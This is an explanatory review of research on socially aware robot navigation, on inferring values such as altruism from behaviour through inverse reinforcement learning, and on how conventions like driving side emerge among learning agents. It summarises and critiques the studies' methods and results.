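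Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *HUMAIN*, use SCAND to train a robot to take account of body language. They reason that people's posture, gait and head direction show where they are about to walk, and that a robot misses this if it treats them as moving dots. But working out everyone's posture takes more computing power than many robots have, so they train two networks. The "teacher" receives camera images, the robot's recent movements, its goal, and the position, facing direction and 30 body points of up to ten people. From 1.5 seconds of this data, it learns to predict where the human driver steered over the next 3 seconds. The "student" receives only the images and the goal. It learns to predict the driver's path and to reproduce the values the teacher computes just before its final output. Song and colleagues hope that this lets the student pick up what the teacher has learned from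 posture without having to measure posture itself.

On about 2,000 samples from a robot that was not in the training data, the student's predictions were on average 0.58 metres from the driver's actual path, compared with 0.75 metres for the best of four rival systems. Averaged over all four rivals and three measures of error, the improvement was 29.8%.

Very little of the gain seems to come from body language. When Song and colleagues trained a teacher without any body points, its student was off by 0.585 metres, compared with 0.578 for the full version, and its heading predictions were very slightly better. Much of the gain more likely comes from the information the student gets about the goal. It receives the position of a point 15 metres further along the driver's own route, while three of the competing methods get a picture of the goal. Song and colleagues say this largely explains why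 the student is better at predicting where the robot ends up.

They also tested the student on a real robot, which steered left when a person approached diagonally from the right, and right when a person approached from the left. They do not consider it ready for open use because crowds and unexpected behaviour still cause trouble, and they warn that the recordings may reflect the drivers' own preferences.

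### Other countries and other robots

A robot that learns by copying human operators in one city may be rude in another. *ACME* is a dataset made to show such differences. Eight teams in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore collected 29 hours of recordings from human-operated robots, and seven of them also filmed pedestrians from above for a total of 43.5 hours.

Pedestrians tend to pass each other on the same side that people drive on in their country. In the American and German recordings, people clearly pass on the right. In Japan and Singapore, they tend to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but the pattern is weaker in narrow corridors. In crowds, people also follow closely behind one another and form lanes. A robot in a packed corridor in Singapore might therefore do better to follow the person in front than to keep left.

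It is harder to say whether culture affects personal space. People leave less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences between countries to culture, because two corridors both classed as narrow may differ in width. Another complication is that one of the Japanese sites was a science museum, where people walk slowly and stop to look at things. In open areas, the distance people kept in front of them was similar everywhere.

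The robot's body matters as well. In Singapore the team used a four-legged robot at most 40 centimetres tall, and in Spain a wheeled one 1.33 metres tall. Both could play short spoken phrases, but the operators of the small robot used "Attention, robot here" in a wider range of situations, presumably because people overlook something at knee height. In Japan, people walked along holding suitcase-shaped robots and needed to say "Excuse me" much more rarely, since pedestrians reacted to the person. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because most sites used a different robot, so the differences may come from the place rather than the robot. Even skilled operators sometimes resorted to spoken phrases.

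Two existing navigation networks, both trained partly on SCAND, did much worse on the new ACME recordings. For one of them, the average error at the end of the predicted path rose from 0.46 metres on SCAND to 0.85 on ACME. Some of this gap is due to the network's training on SCAND, and its error on a third dataset was similar (0.83 metres).

*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator adjust the robot's social behaviour after training. Four settings, each from −1 to 1, control how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it yields and how far it respects groups. The planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. It can propose several different paths for the same scene instead of averaging routes to the left and right. A separate program then adjusts the chosen path to the robot's physical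 limits and tries to keep it clear of obstacles.

In simulation, the settings mostly did what their names suggest. Raising the distance setting from its lowest to its highest value increased the robot's average distance from the nearest person from 2.27 to 3.28 metres. Changing the passing setting switched the robot from a strong preference for one side to a strong preference for the other. A robot moved from Michigan to Singapore would need that switch. At the highest setting for respecting groups, the robot spent 7.5% of its time between people walking together, compared with 20% at the lowest.

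The settings also affect one another. A robot set to keep its distance never went between people walking together, even with the group setting at neutral. When Schaible and colleagues set the robot to respect groups fully but keep minimal distance, it spent 17% of its time between companions. The two instructions conflict, and the robot mostly followed the one about distance.

SoGuDiff learned these norms by imitating a planner. Schaible and colleagues wrote a penalty for each norm, based on research about pedestrians, and the planner searched for paths with low penalties. The simulated pedestrians never reacted to the robot, so it could not learn from their reactions. Someone who knows the local customs still has to choose the settings, although the researchers suggest that a future version might choose them itself.

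### Is a human-like path a polite one?

Song and colleagues measure politeness by how closely the predicted path follows the human driver's, because comfort is subjective and hard to measure. This is a reasonable stand-in, since the drivers were trying to be polite. But it penalises harmless differences from the driver's path and can fail to detect rude ones.

Their measure compares 12 points over 3 seconds. A robot that keeps half a metre further from everybody than the driver did would be 0.5 metres out at every point but bother nobody. A second robot might match the driver exactly at nine points but be 1.2 metres out at the other three because it cuts between two people who are talking. Its average error would be 3 × 1.2 / 12 = 0.3 metres, so it would get the better score. An average error of 0.58 metres is also larger than the intimate zone, so it is weak evidence of whether a robot stayed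 out of that zone.

Marpally and colleagues gave an ordinary planner with no social rules the same tasks as the human operators, and found that a common measure, the greatest gap between the two paths, did not reflect how often the planner failed. By that measure, the planner strayed about as far from the human path in ACME as in older datasets. But it failed at least twice as often per minute in ACME, usually because somebody was standing where it was supposed to go.

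Francis and colleagues conclude that people have to judge some aspects of a robot's behaviour. Sensors can count collisions, but politeness often needs a human evaluator, and comfort is by definition how people feel. However, participants at the symposium behind the guidelines said that people new to robots forgive fewer mistakes than robot researchers do, so a laboratory that tests on its own staff may get overly favourable ratings. Francis and colleagues therefore recommend established questionnaires, and suggest watching how people's behaviour changes around different robots.

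Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, relied on ratings and chose a written rule over learned behaviour. They work for Woven by Toyota, which is preparing a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Japan, and they wanted the robot to react predictably and from far away. It drives down the middle of the hallway and moves to the left when it detects an oncoming person 8 metres ahead. It uses learning to detect people, but not to decide how to respond to them.

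The distance came from a pilot study with ten people. When the robot moved over at 6 metres, it felt uncomfortably close, while at 10 metres some people were confused about what it was doing. A robot that always kept to the side made some of them anxious, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly move.

In the main study, 42 employees walked towards the robot in a mock hallway. When the robot moved over early, they rated it 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness on a seven-point scale, significantly higher than when it stopped, slowed down or carried on at a steady speed. They also found moving over early more polite than slowing down or carrying on, though not significantly more polite than stopping. The robot drove 20 centimetres closer to the wall when it moved over early, so the extra room may explain part of the difference in ratings. Shiba and colleagues did not test a robot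 that had learned from human paths.

Even so, the result casts some doubt on whether robots should be judged polite by how closely they imitate people. Simulated crowds look realistic when people react to each other from a couple of metres away, so a robot that copied pedestrians perfectly would probably move over much later than these participants liked. People may expect a machine more than a metre long to give earlier notice than another pedestrian would.

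The rule did not help at blind corners, where the robot cannot see anybody 8 metres away. Participants had no clear favourite among the robot's behaviours there. Some wanted it to stop, slow down or move aside so that they could tell it had noticed them. Others preferred it to carry on smoothly and were happy to step aside themselves.

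## Can an agent infer values such as altruism by watching people act?

A robot that copies people's paths may learn little about what those people value. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much the players of a cooking game valued helping a stranger, and then gave the inferred values to simulated agents. The agents picked up a difference between two groups of players. But very different aims can lead to the same behavior, and in some cases watching more of it does not show which aim people have.

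### Passing an onion

The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in side-by-side kitchens, and each tries to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points for the chef who delivers it. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further to get them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time the chef could have spent on another soup.

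The players were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, each player controlled the chef on the left. A program controlled the chef on the right, though the players did not know this. Whenever that chef walked past the bridge empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared on the bridge as a call for help. White players passed an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino players passed 0.24. Oliveira and colleagues had expected Latino players to pass more because earlier research describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist.

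The two groups overlapped a great deal. The standard deviation was 0.21 among White players and 0.28 among Latino players, and the gap between the averages was less than half of either figure. Men also shared more than women, and the researchers estimated that this effect was twice as large as the difference between the groups. Women made up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players. The researchers confirmed that the Latino players still shared significantly more as a group, but the agents learned from each group's play without adjustment for gender, so some of what they learned may reflect gender.

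In the second round, the players moved to the harder side. Half of them met a chef that gave them onions, and half met one that never did. The players returned to the left for the third round, where those who had received help shared much more than before, while the others hardly changed. The difference between White and Latino players was statistically significant only in the first round, and the agents learned only from that round.

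### From onions to rewards

Oliveira and colleagues cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences. Each starts when a player picks up an onion and ends when the onion lands on the bridge or in the player's own pot. Only 476 (16%) end on the bridge.

The reward function is a small neural network with 18 inputs. Some describe the player's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, which way the player is facing, and whether the player is on the shortest path to the stove with an onion. The rest describe where onions are: on the bridge, in the pot, in the player's hands or in the other chef's hands. The network uses these inputs to compute a single number, the reward for being in that situation.

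The researchers trained it with a neural-network version of the maximum-entropy method used for pedestrians. This method adjusts the rewards so that a simulated player pursuing them ends up in each situation about as often as the real players did. The program received no explanations and had no earlier training on text, but the researchers did choose its 18 inputs.

The researchers trained one reward function on the White players and one on the Latino players. For comparison, they trained another on only the sequences that ended in sharing and a fourth on only those that did not. Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot, which is the point of the game. The Latino reward function assigned more value than the White one to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion. With the value of onions in the pot set to 1, the other chef holding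 an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino reward function and 0.08 in the White one.

Oliveira and colleagues measure how altruistic a reward function is with a "sharing ratio". They rescale the rewards, then divide the average reward per step on the way to the bridge by the average reward per step on the way to the pot. For example, averages of 0.4 towards the bridge and 0.5 towards the pot give a ratio of 0.8. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained only on cooking.

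### What transferred

The researchers then rearranged the kitchen in six ways, moving the player, the onions and the counters. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new layouts, more in two, and about the same in one. They applied the old reward functions without further training, and the Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in every layout. This shows an advantage of learning rewards, because a memorised sequence of moves would have been useless in a new kitchen. But the people in the study had played only the original layout, so we don't know whether they would have shared as much as the agents did in the new ones.

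The last test is a donation task rather than a kitchen task. One agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. At every step, each has to pay 1 unit, or occasionally 2. From time to time, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, and the other only 2. The first agent decides at each step whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit.

Because onions have no use in this task, Oliveira and colleagues manually replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". The resource was money, so the agent received a reward of 1 for every step on which it had money. It also received 0.27 or 0.08, depending on whose play it had learned from, for every step on which the other agent had money. The researchers added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The agent then learned when to donate by trial and error over 100,000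 practice runs.

A rough calculation shows how 0.27 and 0.08 affect when each agent should donate. An agent that runs out of money for one step loses the reward of 1 and receives the penalty of 1, so it is 2 worse off. Suppose that a donated unit keeps the other agent from running out for one more step. This is worth 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent, so it should donate if the chance that donating will later make it run out for a step is less than 0.27 / 2, or 13.5%. For the White-trained agent, the limit is 0.08 / 2, or 4%. In the experiment, the Latino-trained agent did donate more often, and the agents tended to donate more when they had plenty of money and the other agent had none.

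The agent, then, carried over from the kitchen how much it valued the other agent having something relative to having it itself. The researchers supplied the idea that an onion and a coin are both resources. Another designer might have matched "I have the resource" to the chef holding an onion, which was also among the inputs, and the agent might then have behaved differently. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that handmade features can introduce bias, and they leave learning general features from many tasks to future work.

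They also have not tested whether Latino people would donate more than White people in this game. If Latino people did not donate more, the agent would be what the paper calls culturally misaligned. That could easily happen, because people's generosity depends on how they interpret the situation. The paper cites a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

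### A tendency to share is not a norm of sharing

An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), described the result as the first demonstration that AI agents could potentially learn "their values and norms" by observing and interacting with people. The published version uses the more cautious phrase "culturally-typical behaviors and values", which is closer to what the experiment measured. But "values" is still a strong word for the difference, which was a tenth of an onion per soup.

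The game had no sanctions. Nobody showed disapproval when a player ignored the exclamation mark, and the second-round chef was randomly assigned to be helpful or selfish, whatever the player had done in the first round. Players received a flat 2 dollars, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues also did not ask players what they believed others did or approved of, which is needed to identify a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. A player may have shared because she thought it was expected, felt sorry for the other chef, or was curious about the bridge.

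The agent also learns an average of the group's behaviour. In both groups the standard deviation was larger than the mean, which suggests that some players shared a lot and many shared little or nothing. A group in which everybody passes an onion now and then may have a mild custom of helping. Another group could have the same average because a quarter of the players pass one for every soup and the rest never do, and its players may hold two opposed views about what the game is for. A single reward function for the whole group would not distinguish these cases. An agent that had learned this average could help about as often as the group did without being able to recognise when a player had broken a norm.

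### Different aims, same conduct

More than one reward function can explain a person's behavior, even when their every move is recorded. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given way of acting is optimal. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every situation, the chosen action is worth at least as much as any other, counting the immediate reward and the discounted rewards that follow.

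In a much simpler kitchen, a player spends each turn helping at the bridge, cooking at the stove or resting in the corner, and her choice doesn't limit what she can do later. If she always helps, a reward function fits her behaviour as long as helping brings at least as much reward as cooking and at least as much as resting. One that fits gives 10 for helping, 9 for cooking and 0 for resting, and another gives 10 for helping, 0 for cooking and 9 for resting. The first describes someone who likes to be useful and would almost as soon cook, while the second describes someone who hates cooking. Both players would always help while the bridge is open, but if it closed, the first would go to the stove and the second to the corner.

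A reward of 0 for everything also meets the condition, because helping is as good as any other action to a player who doesn't care what happens. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour stand out most from the alternatives. They also preferred simple functions, with rewards in only a few situations, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In the example, these criteria give a reward for helping and nothing for cooking or resting. That reward function rules out the player who doesn't care, but it would be wrong about both of the other players as soon as the bridge closed.

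People do not always choose the best action, and their lapses are informative. Someone who sometimes cooks but never rests probably prefers cooking to resting. But even with this information, an observer cannot fully determine the person's reward function, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for people who choose better actions more often. Suppose there are 100 situations with 6 possible actions in each, so that the reward function consists of 600 unknown numbers. The observer can find out how often the person takes each action, but the six frequencies in a situation must add up to 1, so each situation supplies only 5 independent facts, or 500 in all. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each situation, because the frequencies alone do not show whether an action is attractive in itself or for where it leads. For example, a player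 may walk to the bridge because she enjoys being there or because she wants the other chef to have an onion.

### Telling aims from mistakes

So far, the observer has known how well the person pursues her aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all her skill, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

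The player who always helps may want to help and be good at it. She may instead want the other chef to fail, but be so incompetent that she always does the exact opposite of what would achieve this. Or she may want nothing and act from a fixed set of habits. Closing the bridge no longer helps to decide between these explanations, because all three can predict every move she will ever make. A perfectly incompetent, spiteful player would do whatever a competent, helpful one would do, and the fixed habits can include the same moves.

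Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually reject absurd ones, does not rule out the second and third explanations, absurd as they sound. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can turn the sensible explanation into the spiteful one by reversing the aims and then reversing the planner. This takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's aims from their exact opposite.

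The explanation by habit does even better. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanation by habit is just that description plus a reward of 0, so it is close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation needs more information, including which of the person's actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. A learner that looked only for the shortest explanation would therefore be likely to conclude that people want nothing.

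Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest if the programming language is reasonable. They only conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, citing the number of known biases and how much people disagree about what is rational. But the reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more natural example than the spiteful helper. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning she matches Bob's bet and both show their cards. If she wants the money, she has presumably worked out the odds and expects to win. But she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a big hand, in which case his confidence has convinced her that his cards are better.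 These aims are opposites, yet the call fits either one, depending on whether Alice expects to win. People could tell which aim a real Alice had by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who do this are already assuming a great deal about how others think.

The onion game has the same difficulty on a small scale. A player who never shared may not have cared about the other chef, or may not have noticed the exclamation mark while hurrying to make soup. Before the game, players had to show that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup, but apparently not that they could use the bridge. The method treats both kinds of player as placing little value on the other chef's onions.

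People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that a learner cannot get them from observation alone, however long it watches, so someone must build them in.

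### Making assumptions about mistakes

People's mistakes are often systematic, but programs that infer values from behavior usually assume that people are roughly rational and make random mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work. A program that instead assumed she cared too much about short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that she could write it again.

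Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn the planner from data. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person was close to rational or that her goals in some of the tasks were already known. They tested this on simulated people with built-in biases, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, who moved around a grid. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network was an imprecise planner, which reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

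A bias can help an observer who knows about it infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever she wants, so the observer can't infer her aims from her route. An optimist risks passing the hole to reach the larger of two rewards, so the observer can tell which one she prefers.

A wrong assumption about a person, though, may badly distort what an agent infers about that person's values. When the care robot saw a resident wait for her snack, it assumed that she was as patient as itself and inferred that something besides the snack was worth at least 1 to her. If her discount factor is actually 0.5, waiting is worth only 5 to her, so the other thing must be worth at least 5. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that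 under each of the three most common models of human behaviour, a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong idea of what the person's actions lead to, can produce a very different reward function. These results concern the worst case, and typical errors may be milder. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check the reward functions it produces.

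### Watching in more than one setting

Closing the bridge showed whether the player preferred cooking or resting. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a method. They set aside differences in rewards that never affect behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations express the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They then prove that an observer who can design the settings freely can work out the rest of a person's rewards from a small number of well-chosen settings, unless the person is indifferent to everything. Cao and colleagues similarly find that two sufficiently different settings are enough for the slightly random people in their model.

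Having people play all seven layouts would have been an easy improvement to the onion study, because their choices would have shown how many extra steps they were willing to take to help. A version without the exclamation mark might have shown whether people were helping the other chef or responding to the signal.

In everyday life, an observer can rarely change someone's situation to see how they act. Amin, Jiang and Singh consider an agent that acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises her. The setting changes from task to task without the agent having to arrange it, and the demonstrations come when the agent's estimate of her values has just failed.

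Both sets of proofs about varied settings rely on a correct model of how the person chooses, so they solve Ng and Russell's problem but not Armstrong and Mindermann's. Changing the kitchen would not reveal that a player always does the opposite of what she wants, because she would do so in every kitchen.

### A person who acts so as to teach

In all these methods, the agent watches a person act as she normally would. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is an inefficient way to teach. Someone who wants a robot to make coffee should not just make a cup as quickly as possible, but also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been left on the heat.

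"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes value learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want her to have coffee, not want any itself.

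In their main example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that started with no information about θ can infer only that it is below 0.5, so it takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her.

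If she makes one of each, she gets 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But a robot that assumes she chose whatever was worth most on her own turn will conclude that she values the two equally. It will then make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than she would otherwise have got from the robot's turn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although this gets her the most on her own turn only when θ is exactly 0.5.

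They also tested the idea in simulation, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions on a grid. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was but little else. A simulated teacher also visited other good areas along the way, and the robot then did significantly better on its own. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a much faster way to solve such games, which also works when people are not fully rational. Teaching emerged in the paper's larger problems too.

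Even when a person teaches a robot, the robot must make assumptions about how her actions relate to her aims, and it must recognize when she is teaching. If a player passes ten onions in a row to show a robot how the bridge works, and the robot takes this for ordinary play, it will greatly overestimate her generosity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a real person to follow the ideal teaching strategy, and they leave open how a person and a robot would come to understand each other.

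Their game also has only one person, who teaches her own preferences. A player in the onion game could teach this way that she likes to share, but she would probably need someone else in the kitchen who objects when she keeps the onions to show that sharing is expected of her.

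## How do conventions form among agents that only act on one another?

Agents can form a convention where none existed by reacting only to how their meetings with one another turn out. Chen and colleagues' simulated walkers came to pass each other mostly on the right before anybody penalised them for passing on the left. In most of the experiments so far, by contrast, a robot or program tried to learn a norm or preference that people already had. Conventions that agents form among themselves work well for the agents that share them, but people may have settled on different ones.

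### Choosing a side of the road

Two drivers meet head-on, and each has to keep left or keep right without knowing what the other will do. In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) give each driver 4 points if they choose the same side and −1 if they don't. Suppose each driver updates its estimates of the two sides as the care robot did, but closes only a tenth of the gap each time, and usually picks the side with the higher estimate.

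In an example with four drivers, A, B, C and D, all estimates start at 0. In the first round, A and B meet and both happen to keep left, so each now values left at 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. C keeps right, D keeps left, and they collide. C now values right at −0.1 and D values left at −0.1, so next time C will try left and D will try right.

In the second round, A keeps left, D keeps right, and they collide. A's estimate for left falls to 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.4) = 0.26, which is still above its 0 for right. D now values both sides at −0.1. B and C meet and both keep left, which raises B's estimate for left to 0.76 and C's to 0.4. Three of the four drivers now prefer left, and D will soon join them. If D tries left next, it gets 4 and values left at 0.31. If it tries right, it collides again and values right at −0.19, which is below its −0.1 for left.

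In a larger population, a small lead for one side grows in the same way. If a share p of the drivers keep left, keeping left earns 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 on average, and keeping right earns 4 − 5p. Both earn 1.5 when the drivers are evenly split. When 55% keep left, keeping left earns 1.75 and keeping right earns 1.25, so more drivers switch to left and the difference widens. Chance decides which side gets the lead. In Mukherjee and colleagues' simulations, left and right became the convention about equally often.

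### Meeting strangers in private

In a 2007 workshop paper, *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau say that earlier models of how conventions form typically let each agent observe many of the others' meetings. Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, asked whether a population would still settle on one convention if every meeting were private. Their agents met a random partner each time, could not tell partners apart, and learned only from their own meetings, but a shared convention still emerged.

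In the 2008 study, Mukherjee and colleagues placed 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid and compared several learning rules:

| Learning rule | How an agent learns | Rounds until a convention formed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Estimates what each side is worth, as in the example | About 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | Adjusts its probability of choosing each side, faster when it is doing badly | About 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | Keeps a record of its partners' choices and picks the best reply | About 50,000 |

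Fictitious play requires an agent to know which side its partner chose, but in this game the payoff already gives that away.

The researchers counted a convention as established once the average payoff reached 3.5. The Q-learners could never average 4, because they picked a side at random a tenth of the time. Even after all had settled on the left, each would still drive on the right 5% of the time. Two drivers would then choose the same side in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of meetings and earn about 3.5 on average.

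Mukherjee and colleagues also limited how far away an agent's partners could be, and found that agents with only four neighbours reached a convention fastest. They had thought that small neighbourhoods might settle on different sides and then take a long time to agree. An agent with four neighbours picks each of them about once every four rounds. If it could meet anyone on the grid, it would pick each agent about once every 224 rounds, so its choices would affect any one partner much less.

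Agents that always kept right also helped the learners agree on a side faster, though one such agent alone made no difference. When one agent always kept right and another always kept left, all the learners still settled on the same side. In one run they settled on the right, even the immediate neighbour of the agent that always kept left.

Sen and Airiau found that two populations that seldom meet can develop different conventions. Suppose one group of drivers keeps left, another keeps right, and a tenth of each driver's meetings are with the other group. Each driver earns 4 when both keep to the same side and −1 when they don't. A driver in the first group then earns 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5 on average by keeping left, and 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5 by keeping right. Everyone would do better with a single convention, but no driver gains by changing sides alone. With these payoffs, the split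 could last as long as fewer than half of all meetings were between the groups. It is less likely to arise if the groups mix a lot, because they then influence each other towards the same side before either has settled on one.

Lewis's idea of a convention fits these results better than Sen and Airiau's term, "norms", because no agent disapproves of a driver on the wrong side, and the only penalty is the collision.

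### When one driver has to wait

Keeping left and keeping right are equally good for everybody, but the options in many everyday conventions are not. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) studies a car waiting to turn onto a main road while another approaches. Each driver can go or yield, and the rewards depend on their roles, their speeds and the gap between them. With a wide gap, both can go and do well. With a gap of 50 metres or less, both lose heavily if they both go. At intermediate gaps, the waiting car can pull out safely but delays the other. The researchers therefore distinguish optimal norms, which bring the highest reward, from compatible norms, which bring less.

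Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a driver on a side road sees a medium-sized gap in traffic. Pulling out is worth 10 to that driver and −6 to the other driver, who is delayed. Waiting is worth 1 to the side-road driver and 10 to the other. The two together do better if the side-road driver waits (11 against 4), but a driver that learns only from its own reward will learn to pull out. Abeywickrama and colleagues' model can subtract part of the other driver's frustration from the reward for pulling out. If that part is half, pulling out is still worth 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 1 for waiting, so the driver will keep doing it.

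Their simulations use 2,000 or 5,000 Q-learners, divided into communities of 1,000, and vary the number of links within and between communities. Agents used to city traffic accept smaller gaps than agents used to country roads. The researchers measure agreement separately for each role and gap size, since a convention may be strong in one situation and weak in another. They report from earlier work that local conventions in some kinds of network usually take a long time to give way to a global one.

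### Norms as correlated equilibria

Two drivers who meet at a crossroads need a way to decide who goes and who stops, and a traffic light provides one. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) presents a theory in which social norms are rules for how people should respond to such signals, and analyses these norms as correlated equilibria.

A convention in Lewis's sense is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own strategy alone. In a correlated equilibrium, each player first sees a signal that is related to the other players' signals. Nobody can gain by ignoring their own signal as long as the others follow theirs.

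Suppose two drivers meet, and each can stop or go. A driver gets 3 if both stop, 3.5 if only that driver goes, 1 if only the other goes, and 0 if both go and crash. If nothing tells the drivers apart, the only equilibrium is for each to go with probability 1/3. They then earn 2.33 each on average and crash in one meeting out of nine.

The drivers could also have a light that shows red to both of them a third of the time, and otherwise shows red to one and green to the other. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so going earns 3.5 and stopping 3. A driver who sees red knows that the other is equally likely to have red or green. Stopping then earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and going earns 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.75. Each driver does best by following the light if the other does, so this is a correlated equilibrium. They each earn 2.5 on average and never crash.

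In Puelma Touzel's model, agents meet in pairs, compare how well their norms have worked, and adopt the better one. When the agents are drivers and a traffic light shows red to both half the time, stopping at red takes over from the great majority of starting points. If it shows red to both only a fifth of the time, the reverse norm of going at red and stopping at green can also take over if enough agents start with it. The signal could also be which driver is approaching from the right.

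Puelma Touzel defines a norm as a belief about both what one should do and what the other person will do. This resembles Bicchieri's account, but leaves out the belief that others think one ought to comply. The model is a set of equations for a population whose members copy what succeeds. None of them learn from their own payoffs, so we can't tell from it whether Sen and Airiau's learners would find such norms.

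### Learning to drive on the wrong side

Developers often train an agent by self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself or with other agents that are learning at the same time. Self-play has produced excellent players of chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But an agent that learns to drive by self-play may drive skilfully and still keep to the wrong side of the road.

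Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied conventions using ten simulated drivers on a grid. A driver gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 5 for hitting another driver. The researchers trained 20 separate populations. Some learned to drive on the left and the others on the right. A driver moved to a population that drove on the opposite side did much worse than in its original population.

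Their remedy was to show the learner a few actions from the group it was going to join. It still practised by self-play, but with a second aim:

objective = expected reward + λ × sum of the log probabilities of the observed actions

The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. A learner scores log 0.5 = −0.69 if it gave an observed action a probability of 0.5, and −0.11 if it gave the action a probability of 0.9. Driving on the left and driving on the right bring the same reward, so even this small difference can favour one over the other.

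Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for the learner to reach the right convention. A learner that only imitated those twenty actions drove badly. Self-play had taught the drivers how to reach their destinations without crashing, so the observations only had to show which side of the road to use.

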